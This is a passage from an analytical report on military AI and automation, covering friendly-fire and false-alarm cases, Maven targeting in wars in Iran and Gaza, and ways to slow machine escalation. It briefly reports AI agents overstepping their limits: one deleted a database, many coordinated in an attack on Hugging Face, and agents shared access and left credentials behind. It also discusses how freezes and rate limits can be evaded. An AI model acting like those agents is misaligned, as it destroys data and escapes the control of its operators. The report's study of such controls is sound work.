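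*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but this information never reached the crews' training. Training emphasised routine drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track other air traffic.

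After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask. The rule did no further harm in that war only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

### Accurate data, misread by people

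On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and helps aim weapons, correctly showed that the airliner was climbing. The crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might, and the captain ordered two missiles fired.

The Vincennes crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the air crisis lasted 3 minutes and 45 seconds from the airliner's take-off. That was several times as long as the Tornado's attackers had, but no one used the extra time to correct the error.

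Congress and the Navy blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously ignore evidence against it. Ding cites later researchers who put more weight on too much information and awkward displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so during combat operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, told Ding that he had argued fiercely for an indicator of altitude change. His managers objected that the display had little space, that operators might be overloaded and that the radar's wide beam could distort the calculation.

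Ding uses the case to argue that Perrow's theory of normal accidents and the high-reliability school both start their analysis too late, since contractors may create the conditions for an accident years before a crew uses the equipment. Jaffe was recalling arguments from nearly 50 years earlier, and he has an interest in having been right. Still, the Pentagon effectively accepted part of his point in 1988, when the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

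Having a person in the loop therefore did not protect the airliner. An automatic system with the same data might have held its fire, but it might also have fired if its threat criteria were as broad as Patriot's in 2003. The case is a reason not to rely on human approval alone, but it provides little evidence on whether automatic firing would be safer.

The misreading also reached Washington. Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer, first told the public that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing, slower than that and inside the corridor. His report was dated 28 July, more than three weeks after the shootdown. If Iran had retaliated in the first few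 days, American leaders would have chosen their response based on false information that made their own side look justified.

### Crowded skies over the Red Sea and Kuwait

The cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the early hours of 22 December 2024. It was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The Truman's jets were returning from a strike on Yemen, and the Houthis had retaliated with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Gettysburg's crew mistook two of the returning F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

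Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. Gettysburg's crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared on their system as "unknown".

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew on duty did not know the IFF was faulty. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead also had problems. Several sensors that should have caught the error were impaired at the same time. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strike.

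Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio soon after the first shot, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then, both missiles had long since hit or missed. An order within half a minute might have prevented the second launch. The crew of the second jet accelerated and, with some luck, escaped.

The investigation supports only limited conclusions about automation. Navy officials told TWZ that software faults affected how Aegis worked with IFF across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis problems. But the investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. The published findings describe a captain who acted on poor information, and do not suggest that the ship fired by itself. The Navy relieved him of command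 in January 2025.

On 1 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar had not detected the drone and no alarm sounded, according to an Army report described in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The next morning, Kuwait time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely.

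US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences for downing three US F-15Es and said it was investigating the cause, according to Ryan in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Congressional Research Service data also list the jets as lost to friendly fire, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. This establishes who fired but not why. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), citing unnamed sources of The Wall Street Journal, says that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired all three missiles after the American jets had appeared on radar and been declared hostile. If this is right, a person made the final decision to fire each missile. The case is good evidence that a force under attack can mistake its allies for enemies, but it does not show that automation caused the mistake.

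### False warnings of nuclear attack

Missile-warning crews have more time than air-defence crews, but their mistakes could do far more harm. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia.

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a major Soviet attack. Training data had entered the live system just as a circuit briefly failed in a ground station. Ding thinks this coincidence would have been difficult to predict. The United States began preparing to retaliate, but officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of launches.

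In June 1980 a failed computer chip caused further false alarms. The chip was in equipment that sent warning messages to command posts, and it inserted random numbers where the messages should have reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing erratically, command posts received conflicting information, and the sensors were reporting no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that Moscow was on alert for retaliation. Arab News reports that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted the warning because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. He also said that he distrusted the satellite system, which was new,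 and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He could not be sure the alarm was false, since those radars would have detected real missiles only later in their flight.

The Soviet Union had at most half an hour, a missile's flight time, to respond. Its leaders would have needed part of that to confer and send orders, so Petrov had only minutes, though exactly how many is uncertain. He told the BBC 30 years later that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it".

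Petrov's judgement was valuable because it stopped a false report at the lowest level, before frightened leaders had to weigh it with less time left. Arab News credits him with preventing a mistaken nuclear strike, but the evidence doesn't establish that. His superiors would still have had to order a launch, and they might have waited for radar data or found an attack by only five missiles as odd as he did.

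Petrov's central argument also depended on knowledge of how wars start, which the satellite data did not contain. A designer could write a rule to ignore small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it by firing a few missiles at leaders or their communications.

### The accidents available for study

Historians know about these false alarms partly because none led to a nuclear war, which might have left nobody to investigate. Like the lack of any recorded flash war, these three safe endings are weak evidence that the risk is low. If each alarm had carried a 10% chance of war, the chance of all three ending peacefully would still have been about 73%.

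Minor false alarms receive little study because nothing came of them. The US Defense Department's *False Alarms and False Targets* (GulfLINK) counts at least 60 false reports of missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, not including the false targets that Patriot systems detected. Officers cancelled many of these reports within minutes. A fuller record of such cases might show that people are usually good at catching errors, or that they rely on a few checks that could fail together.

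Friendly-fire inquiries have the opposite bias because, like blackout inquiries, they usually begin only after a loss. Hawley mentions reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, but they remained anecdotes. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet on the night of the shootdown but did not fire. Knowing why they held back could be as useful as knowing why they fired at the other two. These cases can show how a failure happens, but they don't allow a fair comparison of human and automatic control without a count of correct decisions.

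### Why the mistakes did not spread

Launching a missile at the wrong aircraft is a fast, irreversible mistake, but it becomes escalation only if it intensifies a conflict or draws in others. The friendly-fire losses did neither, mainly because those who fired and those who were hit were allies, who could talk by radio and had no reason to retaliate. An enemy warship's crew would be unlikely to stop firing because a pilot asked them to.

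An incident in 2003, two days after the loss of the Tornado, came closer to an exchange. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt, according to Ding. The pilot had reacted to a machine's apparent preparation for an attack, as the agents did in the invented case of the two supply networks. The exchange ended there because the pilot and the battery turned out to be on the same side. A rival state would have seen the destruction of its battery as an unprovoked attack.

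The Vincennes case had no such protection, because American and Iranian forces were already shooting at each other. The outcome depended on Iran's restraint. Iran did not openly attack American forces in return, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq. Exhaustion from that war probably did more to prevent escalation than anything the Americans said, especially as their first account was wrong.

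In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could rule out an attack because they had time to check satellites and radars whose data had not passed through the faulty equipment. The two Patriot batteries that gave the same reading on the F/A-18 did not provide a comparable check. Petrov had to rely on judgement because radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about ten minutes, leaving much less time to check other sensors or exercise judgement.

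The other side in each of these cases had no machines programmed to retaliate automatically. If Iran had programmed its coastal missiles to fire at any ship that shot down an Iranian aircraft, the missiles would have attacked the Vincennes within minutes, before Iranian leaders could choose restraint.

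## AI in present military operations

Patriot and Aegis automate the last minutes before a shot. Most newer military AI is used earlier, to find targets, rank them and match them with weapons. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to search drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it.

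The Maven Smart System is spreading quickly. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the United States had gone to war with Iran. NATO's own version became fully operational in June, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

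### One target, from sensor to strike

The table shows how Maven would handle a hypothetical enemy missile launcher parked beside a road. It uses CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on public demonstrations and Palantir's documents, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), which describes the ranking and the damage assessment.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
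|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Watches the map and assigns tasks |
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it | Checks the label |
| Ranking | Lists targets by type and ranks them by strategic importance | Sets the criteria and selects the launcher |
| Weapon choice | Proposes aircraft or other units that could attack, and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike | Selects one |
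| Approval and strike | Provides the screen through which the order goes out | Reviews the target and orders the strike |
| Damage assessment | Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes | Watches the result on video and decides what to attack next |

On this description, a person is in the loop because nothing fires until someone orders it. But the software determines what that person sees, so an officer can reject a bad suggestion more easily than notice that one is missing. In 2024, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding Maven data from 179 sources, and no officer could search them all for a launcher the software had missed.

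The last step leads back to the first, forming a loop. Unlike in the growth models, the software responds to the results of its own side's strikes, not to an enemy's machines.

Palantir added large language models to this system in late 2024 by connecting it to Anthropic's Claude. They let officers ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS cites an unnamed official who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. The evidence on staffing is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the head of the agency that supplies Maven's image analysis as saying that the team exceeded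 that performance. But an exercise is easier than a war, and neither account gives the number of wrong targets each team chose.

### Claims about the Iran war

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and over 2,000 within the first week, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days.

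Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said in March, without naming any systems, that AI tools could cut work from hours or days to seconds. He added that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", as The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports. In September the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to hit the 13,000 targets.

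Cooper's two claims are compatible because the seconds refer to sorting data, not approving strikes. Neither claim covers how long people spent on each final decision or how often they said no, which matters most for human control.

Palantir's chief technology officer called the war the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Palantir sells the Maven system, so it has an interest in saying so. When the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance, Al-Monitor (2026) assumed from the pace of the strikes that it had played a central role. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The official figure of 1,000 is the number of targets American forces hit, and it does not show how they were chosen. Many were probably fixed sites that planners had listed long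 before.

It is also hard to say how much of the pace was due to AI. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Cooper described the attack as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which the United States carried out without Maven. The two comparisons may measure different things, and the 2003 assault needed far more staff. Still, an increase of less than double in 23 years suggests that the number of aircraft and missiles limits a campaign at least as much as the speed of targeting does.

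Israel fought in the same war and said by 11 March that it had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Israel used Maven too, according to five unnamed people cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### How long a reviewer could spend on each target

A cell of 20 people, the size of the 18th Airborne Corps team, would have 240 person-hours a day if it worked in two 12-hour shifts. If it did nothing but review the 1,000 targets from the first 24 hours, each target would get about 14.4 minutes of one person's attention, or 7.2 minutes from each of two people if both had to check it separately.

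Centcom has not published its staffing, and the real cell may have been many times larger. Officers may also have reviewed fixed targets months earlier. On the other hand, the official figure leaves out the candidates that reviewers rejected. If they rejected one for every one they approved, the time per candidate would halve. The calculation also doesn't measure the quality of the review, since a reviewer can spend 14 minutes on a file that lacks a crucial fact.

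According to MeriTalk, Army leaders would like units to speed up to 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. The same ten people would then each have 36 seconds per decision. If each review took two minutes, as in the queue model, the work would need at least 34 people.

This is a goal, not a recorded rate, and other accounts use the number differently. Tom's Hardware reports an official's claim that Maven can generate 1,000 recommendations an hour. In an opinion piece, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026), who campaigns for binding limits on autonomous weapons, writes that the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes an hour. That would be a very different goal from the Army's 1,000 decisions, many of which would be to leave a target alone.

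### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published counts of the dead range from over 150 to over 170, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst had noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but the strike's planners never saw the note because the systems involved did not exchange data.

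Whether AI contributed to the Iran school strike is still in dispute. In March, American officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI all contributed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries that account and says that the Pentagon had not released its own report by mid-October.

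There is therefore strong evidence that the information was outdated, but the evidence about AI comes from press accounts of an unpublished inquiry and does not establish that AI chose the school. The case does show that more review time may not be enough, because a careful officer with an hour to review the strike could still have approved it if the 2019 note was missing from the file.

### Gaza

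Israel's use of AI in Gaza began earlier and has led to the most serious allegations of hasty review. Arab News names several systems, including Habsora ("Gospel") and Lavender, that search surveillance and communications data to propose targets. It reports that analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day, which would be a 730-fold increase if sustained for a year. However, the daily figure is a maximum, and it counts proposed targets rather than those Israel attacked.

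The Israeli outlet +972 described Lavender in 2024 as a system that marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. One intelligence officer told +972 that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. The military also denied using AI to identify anyone as a terrorist and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

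Both accounts could be partly true, because tired or hurried officers may skip an independent examination that the rules require. The officers who spoke to +972 were anonymous, and the military has not published records of how long its reviews took. If reviews typically took 20 seconds, a person was technically in the loop but could do little more than confirm the machine's suggestion.

### Drones and interceptors in Ukraine

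Both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets, according to Arab News. A former Ukrainian deputy defence minister said AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and mapped the targets it found.

Weapons themselves have also become more automated. If jamming cuts the radio link, many attack drones can keep following a target that a pilot has already chosen. Ukraine uses interceptor drones, which are much cheaper than missiles, against Russian attack drones. Some of these interceptors can home in by themselves at the end of the flight. A person usually still picks the target or launches the interceptor.

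Ukrainian developers have practical reasons for not automating targeting further. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that "automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because soldiers camouflage their equipment. This objection may weaken as target recognition improves, and jamming gives both armies a strong reason to improve it.

When an interceptor hits an attack drone, one side's machine has acted against the other's, which did not happen in Gaza. But the encounter ends with the crash, and neither army is known to launch its next raid automatically in response to losing a drone. The people who plan the raids therefore still set the pace of the wider exchange.

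### The military case for speed

The people who built Maven argue that it gives officers more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, told an interviewer that his people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does most of the collecting, the same analyst could examine each target more carefully and still work faster.

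Better information could also prevent some of the kinds of mistakes made in earlier wars. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had no access to the wider air traffic picture. Maven shows friendly forces and civilians on the same map as the targets. A system that had connected the 2019 note to the file on Minab might have saved the school.

Speed may also protect people, because an army that finds a launcher within minutes can destroy it before it fires again. Ten days into the war with Iran, General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90%. These declines are consistent with the argument, but Iran may have been saving its missiles, and the figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of a very large air force.

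The claim that speed shortens wars has less support. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target", but the White House was still counting strikes four weeks later. In September Stanley said the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars would last and asked whether its supplies could sustain one for months or years.

The evidence on accuracy is also mixed. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with an overall 84% for human analysts. The system has probably improved since then. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it bases this on users' ability to check the labels, not on a count of errors.

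*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, where American forces began using it in December 2017. Harm increased, but this doesn't show that Maven was responsible, because the number of strikes it assisted is secret and President Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia earlier in 2017.

Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was right, the mistake would have been about who was in the vehicle, which object recognition cannot determine, and not about whether the vehicle was there.

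A fair test would compare errors in strikes with and without AI. This comparison may be impossible for past strikes because, according to Hehir, the department could not determine whether it had used AI in reported strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024.

Training may determine how much of the promised benefit appears. The Army plans an eight-hour course for Maven operators (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). In Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment, people who knew a little about AI were the ones who relied on it too much.

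### Plans for networks of agents

Maven mostly waits for a person to act. The Pentagon wants software that does more of the work between human actions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with seven priority projects. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from campaign planning to the execution of strikes.

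The military's current systems appear more modest. Palantir's documents describe a tool for building interactive assistants inside Maven. In a March 2026 demonstration, the company fed detections from drones to an agent, which recommended next steps. No public account appears to describe military agents that assign tasks to one another and order attacks without a person's approval.

Several things could slow the plans. According to Harper, a Pentagon official said at a conference in September that secure computing power was one of the department's biggest challenges, because it cannot train models on secret data in commercial data centres. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework for its larger effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces.

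Suppliers can also object, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges defence contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide AI on classified networks. Using several models could reduce the chance that all agents misread the same input in the same way, but it also makes it easier for the military to proceed when one company refuses.

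### Cyber defence and a runaway boat

Armed forces disclose little about how far they have automated the defence of their networks. They use ordinary security software, which blocks hostile traffic and isolates infected computers without waiting for approval. US Army Cyber Command has tested an AI tool called Panoptic Junction that monitors networks for suspicious activity. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished a contest in which programs found and repaired flaws in widely used software without human help, though this does not show that military networks use such programs.

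All of these tools work on the defender's own systems. Letting an agent disable foreign machines without human approval would be riskier, as in the hypothetical case of the two supply networks. No government is known to have confirmed that it allows this, though a government that did allow it would have good reason to keep it secret.

The US Navy has had a clearer loss of control. According to Hehir, a drone boat escaped human control for three minutes during a test and capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. There was no opponent, and no other machine responded. But at 30 knots, a boat covers about 2.8 kilometres in three minutes. If a drone boat ran out of control towards a rival's warship during a crisis, the warship's crew might have to decide whether it was attacking before its operators regained control. A single faulty machine could cause accidental escalation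 in this way.

### If both sides automate

Evidence from these wars shows faster targeting and heavy pressure on the people who review targets. Establishing escalation between rival agents would require different evidence, namely records from both sides showing that one side's automated action set off an automated response, that the responses grew over several rounds, and that they went beyond what either side's leaders had ordered. The Iran war began on a president's order. Iran fired more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days, but automation isn't needed to explain a large retaliation after an attack as large as the one on Iran.

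Such an exchange would also require an opponent with comparable systems. Among countries now at war, Russia comes closest. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. This is an enemy's assessment of one weapon, not of a system that directs a whole campaign. Chinese military writers have for years described AI as central to future war, and the Pentagon's annual reports describe a Chinese concept for using AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in American forces and strike them. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no record of how its systems perform in combat or how much it lets them decide.

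Faster targeting could contribute to escalation even if people make every decision. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI makes people feel less responsible for mistakes, which can make them more willing to use force. Her argument is plausible but hard to test. Faster targeting may also have a simpler effect, which is to remove pauses in the fighting. Commanders used to run out of targets and had to wait while analysts found more, a form of damping in the growth model. When a system produces a new list within minutes of each attack, a pause happens only if the government decides to make one.

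## Ways to stop or slow a fast escalation

In the growth model, a response grows by a factor of g^(T/d) before people can stop it, where T is the intervention time and d is the exchange period. A government or company can shorten T, lengthen d, or lower g by making its systems respond more mildly. In a network, it can also reduce c, the number of systems that each event can reach. These measures reinforce one another. In the example of 73-fold growth, halving T and doubling d together would cut growth to less than threefold.

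### Trading halts

A trading halt lengthens the exchange period from fractions of a second to several minutes, which gives people time to find out what is happening. US regulators introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These two limits do not apply after 3:25 p.m., but a 20% fall ends trading for the day at any time.

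Individual stocks have their own price limits. A large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies the limit is 10%. Both limits are wider for low-priced shares and near the close. If a stock's price stays at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

A limit designed for one kind of crash may not be triggered by another. On the afternoon of the 2010 flash crash, the market-wide rule required a 20% fall, about twice what occurred, before trading would halt. Only a separate five-second pause in futures trading took effect.

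A 7% fall triggered the current market-wide halts four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not reach the 13% limit on any of those days, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members run the halts or trade under them, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those days without a halt.

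Studies of halts in single shares are less favourable. Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin (1994) compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with periods when similar shares moved just as much but kept trading. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than in the comparison cases, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. Halting some shares but not others can also confuse traders. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not price a fund when shares it held had stopped trading.

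A halt may bring on the fall it is meant to interrupt, because traders who expect to be locked in rush to sell first. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% market move and a full closure after a 7% move. On 4 January the market reached the first limit, reopened, and hit the second within minutes. This happened again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how a halt can raise volatility near the limit and make the market more likely to reach it. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where hitting a limit led to a short auction in which investors could still trade.

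Military agents could also produce a magnet effect. An agent has a reason to hurry if its permission to act ends at a known limit and its goal rewards what it achieves before then. Designers could reduce this effect by keeping some useful actions available during the halt, as the Spanish auctions did.

### Halting without an exchange

An exchange can halt trading without traders' cooperation because every order passes through its computers, and regulators make all US exchanges halt together. Rival states have no comparable shared system or regulator. Both might depend on the same cloud or satellite company, but that company would control only part of what they use, and each government would press it to cut off the other.

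A state can still halt its own side. In the two-sided model, growth depends on the product ab, so the exchange stops if either side's response falls to zero. Suppose a force sets its agents to freeze once their response reaches three times its original size. With g at 1.1 and rounds of 2 seconds, they would freeze after 12 rounds, or 24 seconds. The operators would then have the remaining 66 of their 90 seconds to understand an exchange that had grown about threefold. Without the freeze, it would grow 73-fold by the end of the 90 seconds.

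A freeze works only if the rival's machines are merely reacting. If the rival is attacking deliberately, a freeze lets it continue unopposed, and a rival that learned what limit triggers the freeze could set it off on purpose just before an attack. The force could reduce both risks by freezing only the acts that reach into the other side's systems, while its agents kept repairing its own networks and its air defences kept intercepting missiles.

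### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take in a given time. Suppose agents block 10 servers in the first round and 10% more in each round than in the one before. Over the next 45 rounds, they would block about 7,900 servers. With a cap of 20 servers per round, they would block about 860. The exchange continues under the cap, but the total grows steadily instead of exponentially, and people find steady growth much easier to judge.

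The internet depends on a limit of this kind. In October 1986, the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40 because computers responded to lost data by sending more. Van Jacobson and Michael Karels then designed rules that make each computer slow down when it detects losses and gradually speed up again. No central operator enforces these rules, which spread because almost everyone wanted a working network. Two armies may not share that interest during a fight.

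A limit also has to be connected to something that enforces it. Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected its faulty trades in 2012, but had not linked that limit to any control that would stop new orders.

Rate limits on individual agents can miss what a group does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, about 700 of them, together averaged 163 recorded actions an hour. If those actions were spread evenly, each agent made about one every four hours, too few for any sensible individual limit to catch. A cap on the group's total outgoing traffic might have caught the attack. No rate limit helps when a single action does all the damage, as when Replit's agent deleted a database.

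### Separating networks

Separation lowers c, which can bring a network back below the cascade threshold. Power grids use separation as a last resort. In April 2025, the loss of Spain's links to France kept the collapse of the Iberian grid from spreading across the continent.

Separation often fails because of an overlooked connection, such as the software store that OpenAI's agents shared or the keys they left behind. An organisation therefore has to test whether its systems can reach one another, because a network diagram shows only the connections its engineers know about.

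Cutting links can also slow human intervention or cause mistakes, as with the Patriot crew that lacked information about the wider air traffic. It is safer to restrict the links that carry commands and keep those that carry warnings, though one cable or account may carry both.

### Approval for what cannot be undone

Since reviewers cannot keep up with every request, a more workable rule lets agents take reversible steps on their own and requires approval for irreversible ones. If 5% of the 300 hourly requests in the queue example were for irreversible steps, reviewers would have 15 to check each hour. Two reviewers could spend five minutes on each and be busy less than two-thirds of the time.

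The Pentagon has a comparable rule for software, which took effect in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Programmers usually have time for this, but the same rule would be harder to follow during an attack.

An act can also seem reversible to the side that takes it but not to the side it affects. An engineer can restore a blocked server in seconds, but a fuel convoy that missed its departure because of the block may arrive a day late, and the other side may already have retaliated. An act against a rival should count as reversible only if its effects on the rival are reversible too. Many small reversible acts can also add up to something irreversible, so the rule needs a cap on the total.

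### When no approval comes

A system that needs human approval to act also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. The usual advice is that it should do nothing, but whether that is safe depends on what happens while it waits.

When an agent that helps run a power grid requests approval for an action and the engineer on duty does not reply, it should do nothing unless engineers have approved that action in advance. It should not change the voltage at which plants disconnect, for example, because engineers have tested the existing setting and the change can wait until morning. But if the voltage is climbing and the agent could connect equipment to bring it down, waiting for a person could cause a blackout, as in Spain. Engineers can approve this action in advance, within a fixed range, because its effects are predictable and it pushes the grid back towards normal.

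For a ship under missile attack, inaction may be the worse error. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 100 sailors, while firing by mistake at a friendly two-seat jet would kill two people. If the crew counts only expected deaths, firing is better once the chance that the object is a missile exceeds about 2%. If the object might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, the threshold rises to about 74%. A single default therefore cannot suit both the open ocean in wartime and a strait beneath a civilian air route. Including the risk of widening a war would raise both thresholds.

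Before an attack, a ship's captain can set what the ship's defenses do by default, allowing automatic fire only in a certain direction, for a limited time and against objects that behave like missiles. This permission should cover the incoming missile but not the launcher on shore. Shooting down the missile gives the other side's machines little to react to, whereas automatic fire at the launcher would strike the rival's territory. The ship can therefore intercept missiles by default but retaliate only if a person orders it.

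Another option is to pass an unanswered request to someone else. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's 28 September 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment does this on a much slower timescale. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, if an official does not answer an approval request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo speeds up the supply of counter-drone systems but does not change the rules for using them.

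### Making the stop work sooner

Better alarms and interfaces shorten the intervention time, but much of the delay in the cases with the best-documented timelines came after the alarm, including more than five hours at OpenAI on 19 July 2026. An organisation can save much of that time by deciding in advance who may order a stop, telling that person they will not be punished for a false alarm, and preparing a command that stops the agents' programs and revokes their credentials.

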